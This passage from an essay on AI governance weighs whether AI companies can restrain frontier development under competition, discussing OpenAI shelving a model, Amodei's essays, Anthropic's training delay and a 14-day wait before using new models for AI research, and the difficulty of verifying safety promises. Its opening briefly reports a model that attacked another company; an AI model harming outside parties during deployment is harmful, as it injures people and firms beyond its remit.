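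These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while when its rivals don't have to, but they are weak evidence about longer pauses. A firm whose product has just attacked another company has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the loss of customers. OpenAI also shelved only one model and continued to sell others, which is much less than refusing a technology. If it resumes training, that will be equally weak evidence that it had no choice, because it never said it meant to stop for good.

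In his first essay, in September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together. Trent, a sceptical blogger, reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours. He suspects that slowing the most advanced work protects the companies already doing it. If he is right, the agreement shows that restraint can be profitable, but not that firms can hold back when it is unprofitable.

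Governments and companies also took some steps towards binding one another. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents. He also says that the White House accord of September, which six companies signed, calls for outside evaluators like the ones Anthropic had already promised to admit. A hotline helps rivals deal with an accident, but it doesn't limit what either of them builds. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no penalty.

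Outsiders also have trouble seeing whether companies keep such promises. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. In this case competition makes it harder to verify the agreement meant to restrain it. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

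OpenAI itself proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has decided to publish its own figures. Perplexity is much harder for rivals to observe than a battleship under construction, because each company calculates it for itself, so the limits would need inspectors too.

On 30 November Anthropic went further than it had before when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment with people's intentions (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

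This is better evidence of choice than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic wasn't reacting to an incident. The sacrifice was still small. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time, and that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares eleven days earlier. John Child's point about managers with money to spare applies here, since a company that rich can afford a delay that might ruin a weaker one.

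In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risks very small, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. So even a strong advocate of pausing accepts Ellul's dilemma as his fallback. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether anyone has yet tried hard enough to escape it.

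Nearly all of these events concern whether companies train or release a model. They give little evidence for or against the argument that a bank or an army that keeps people in its decisions will lose to one that doesn't.

Anthropic's new waiting period comes closest to testing the claim that societies cannot refuse a technology. Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The rule limits how soon Anthropic can hand part of its own research to AI, and a rival without the rule can start two weeks earlier with each new model. If Anthropic kept the rule for several years and stayed competitive while its rivals ignored it, that would be much better evidence against the claim than any of the pauses. If it quietly dropped the rule after falling behind, Ellul's supporters could reasonably cite the case as support.
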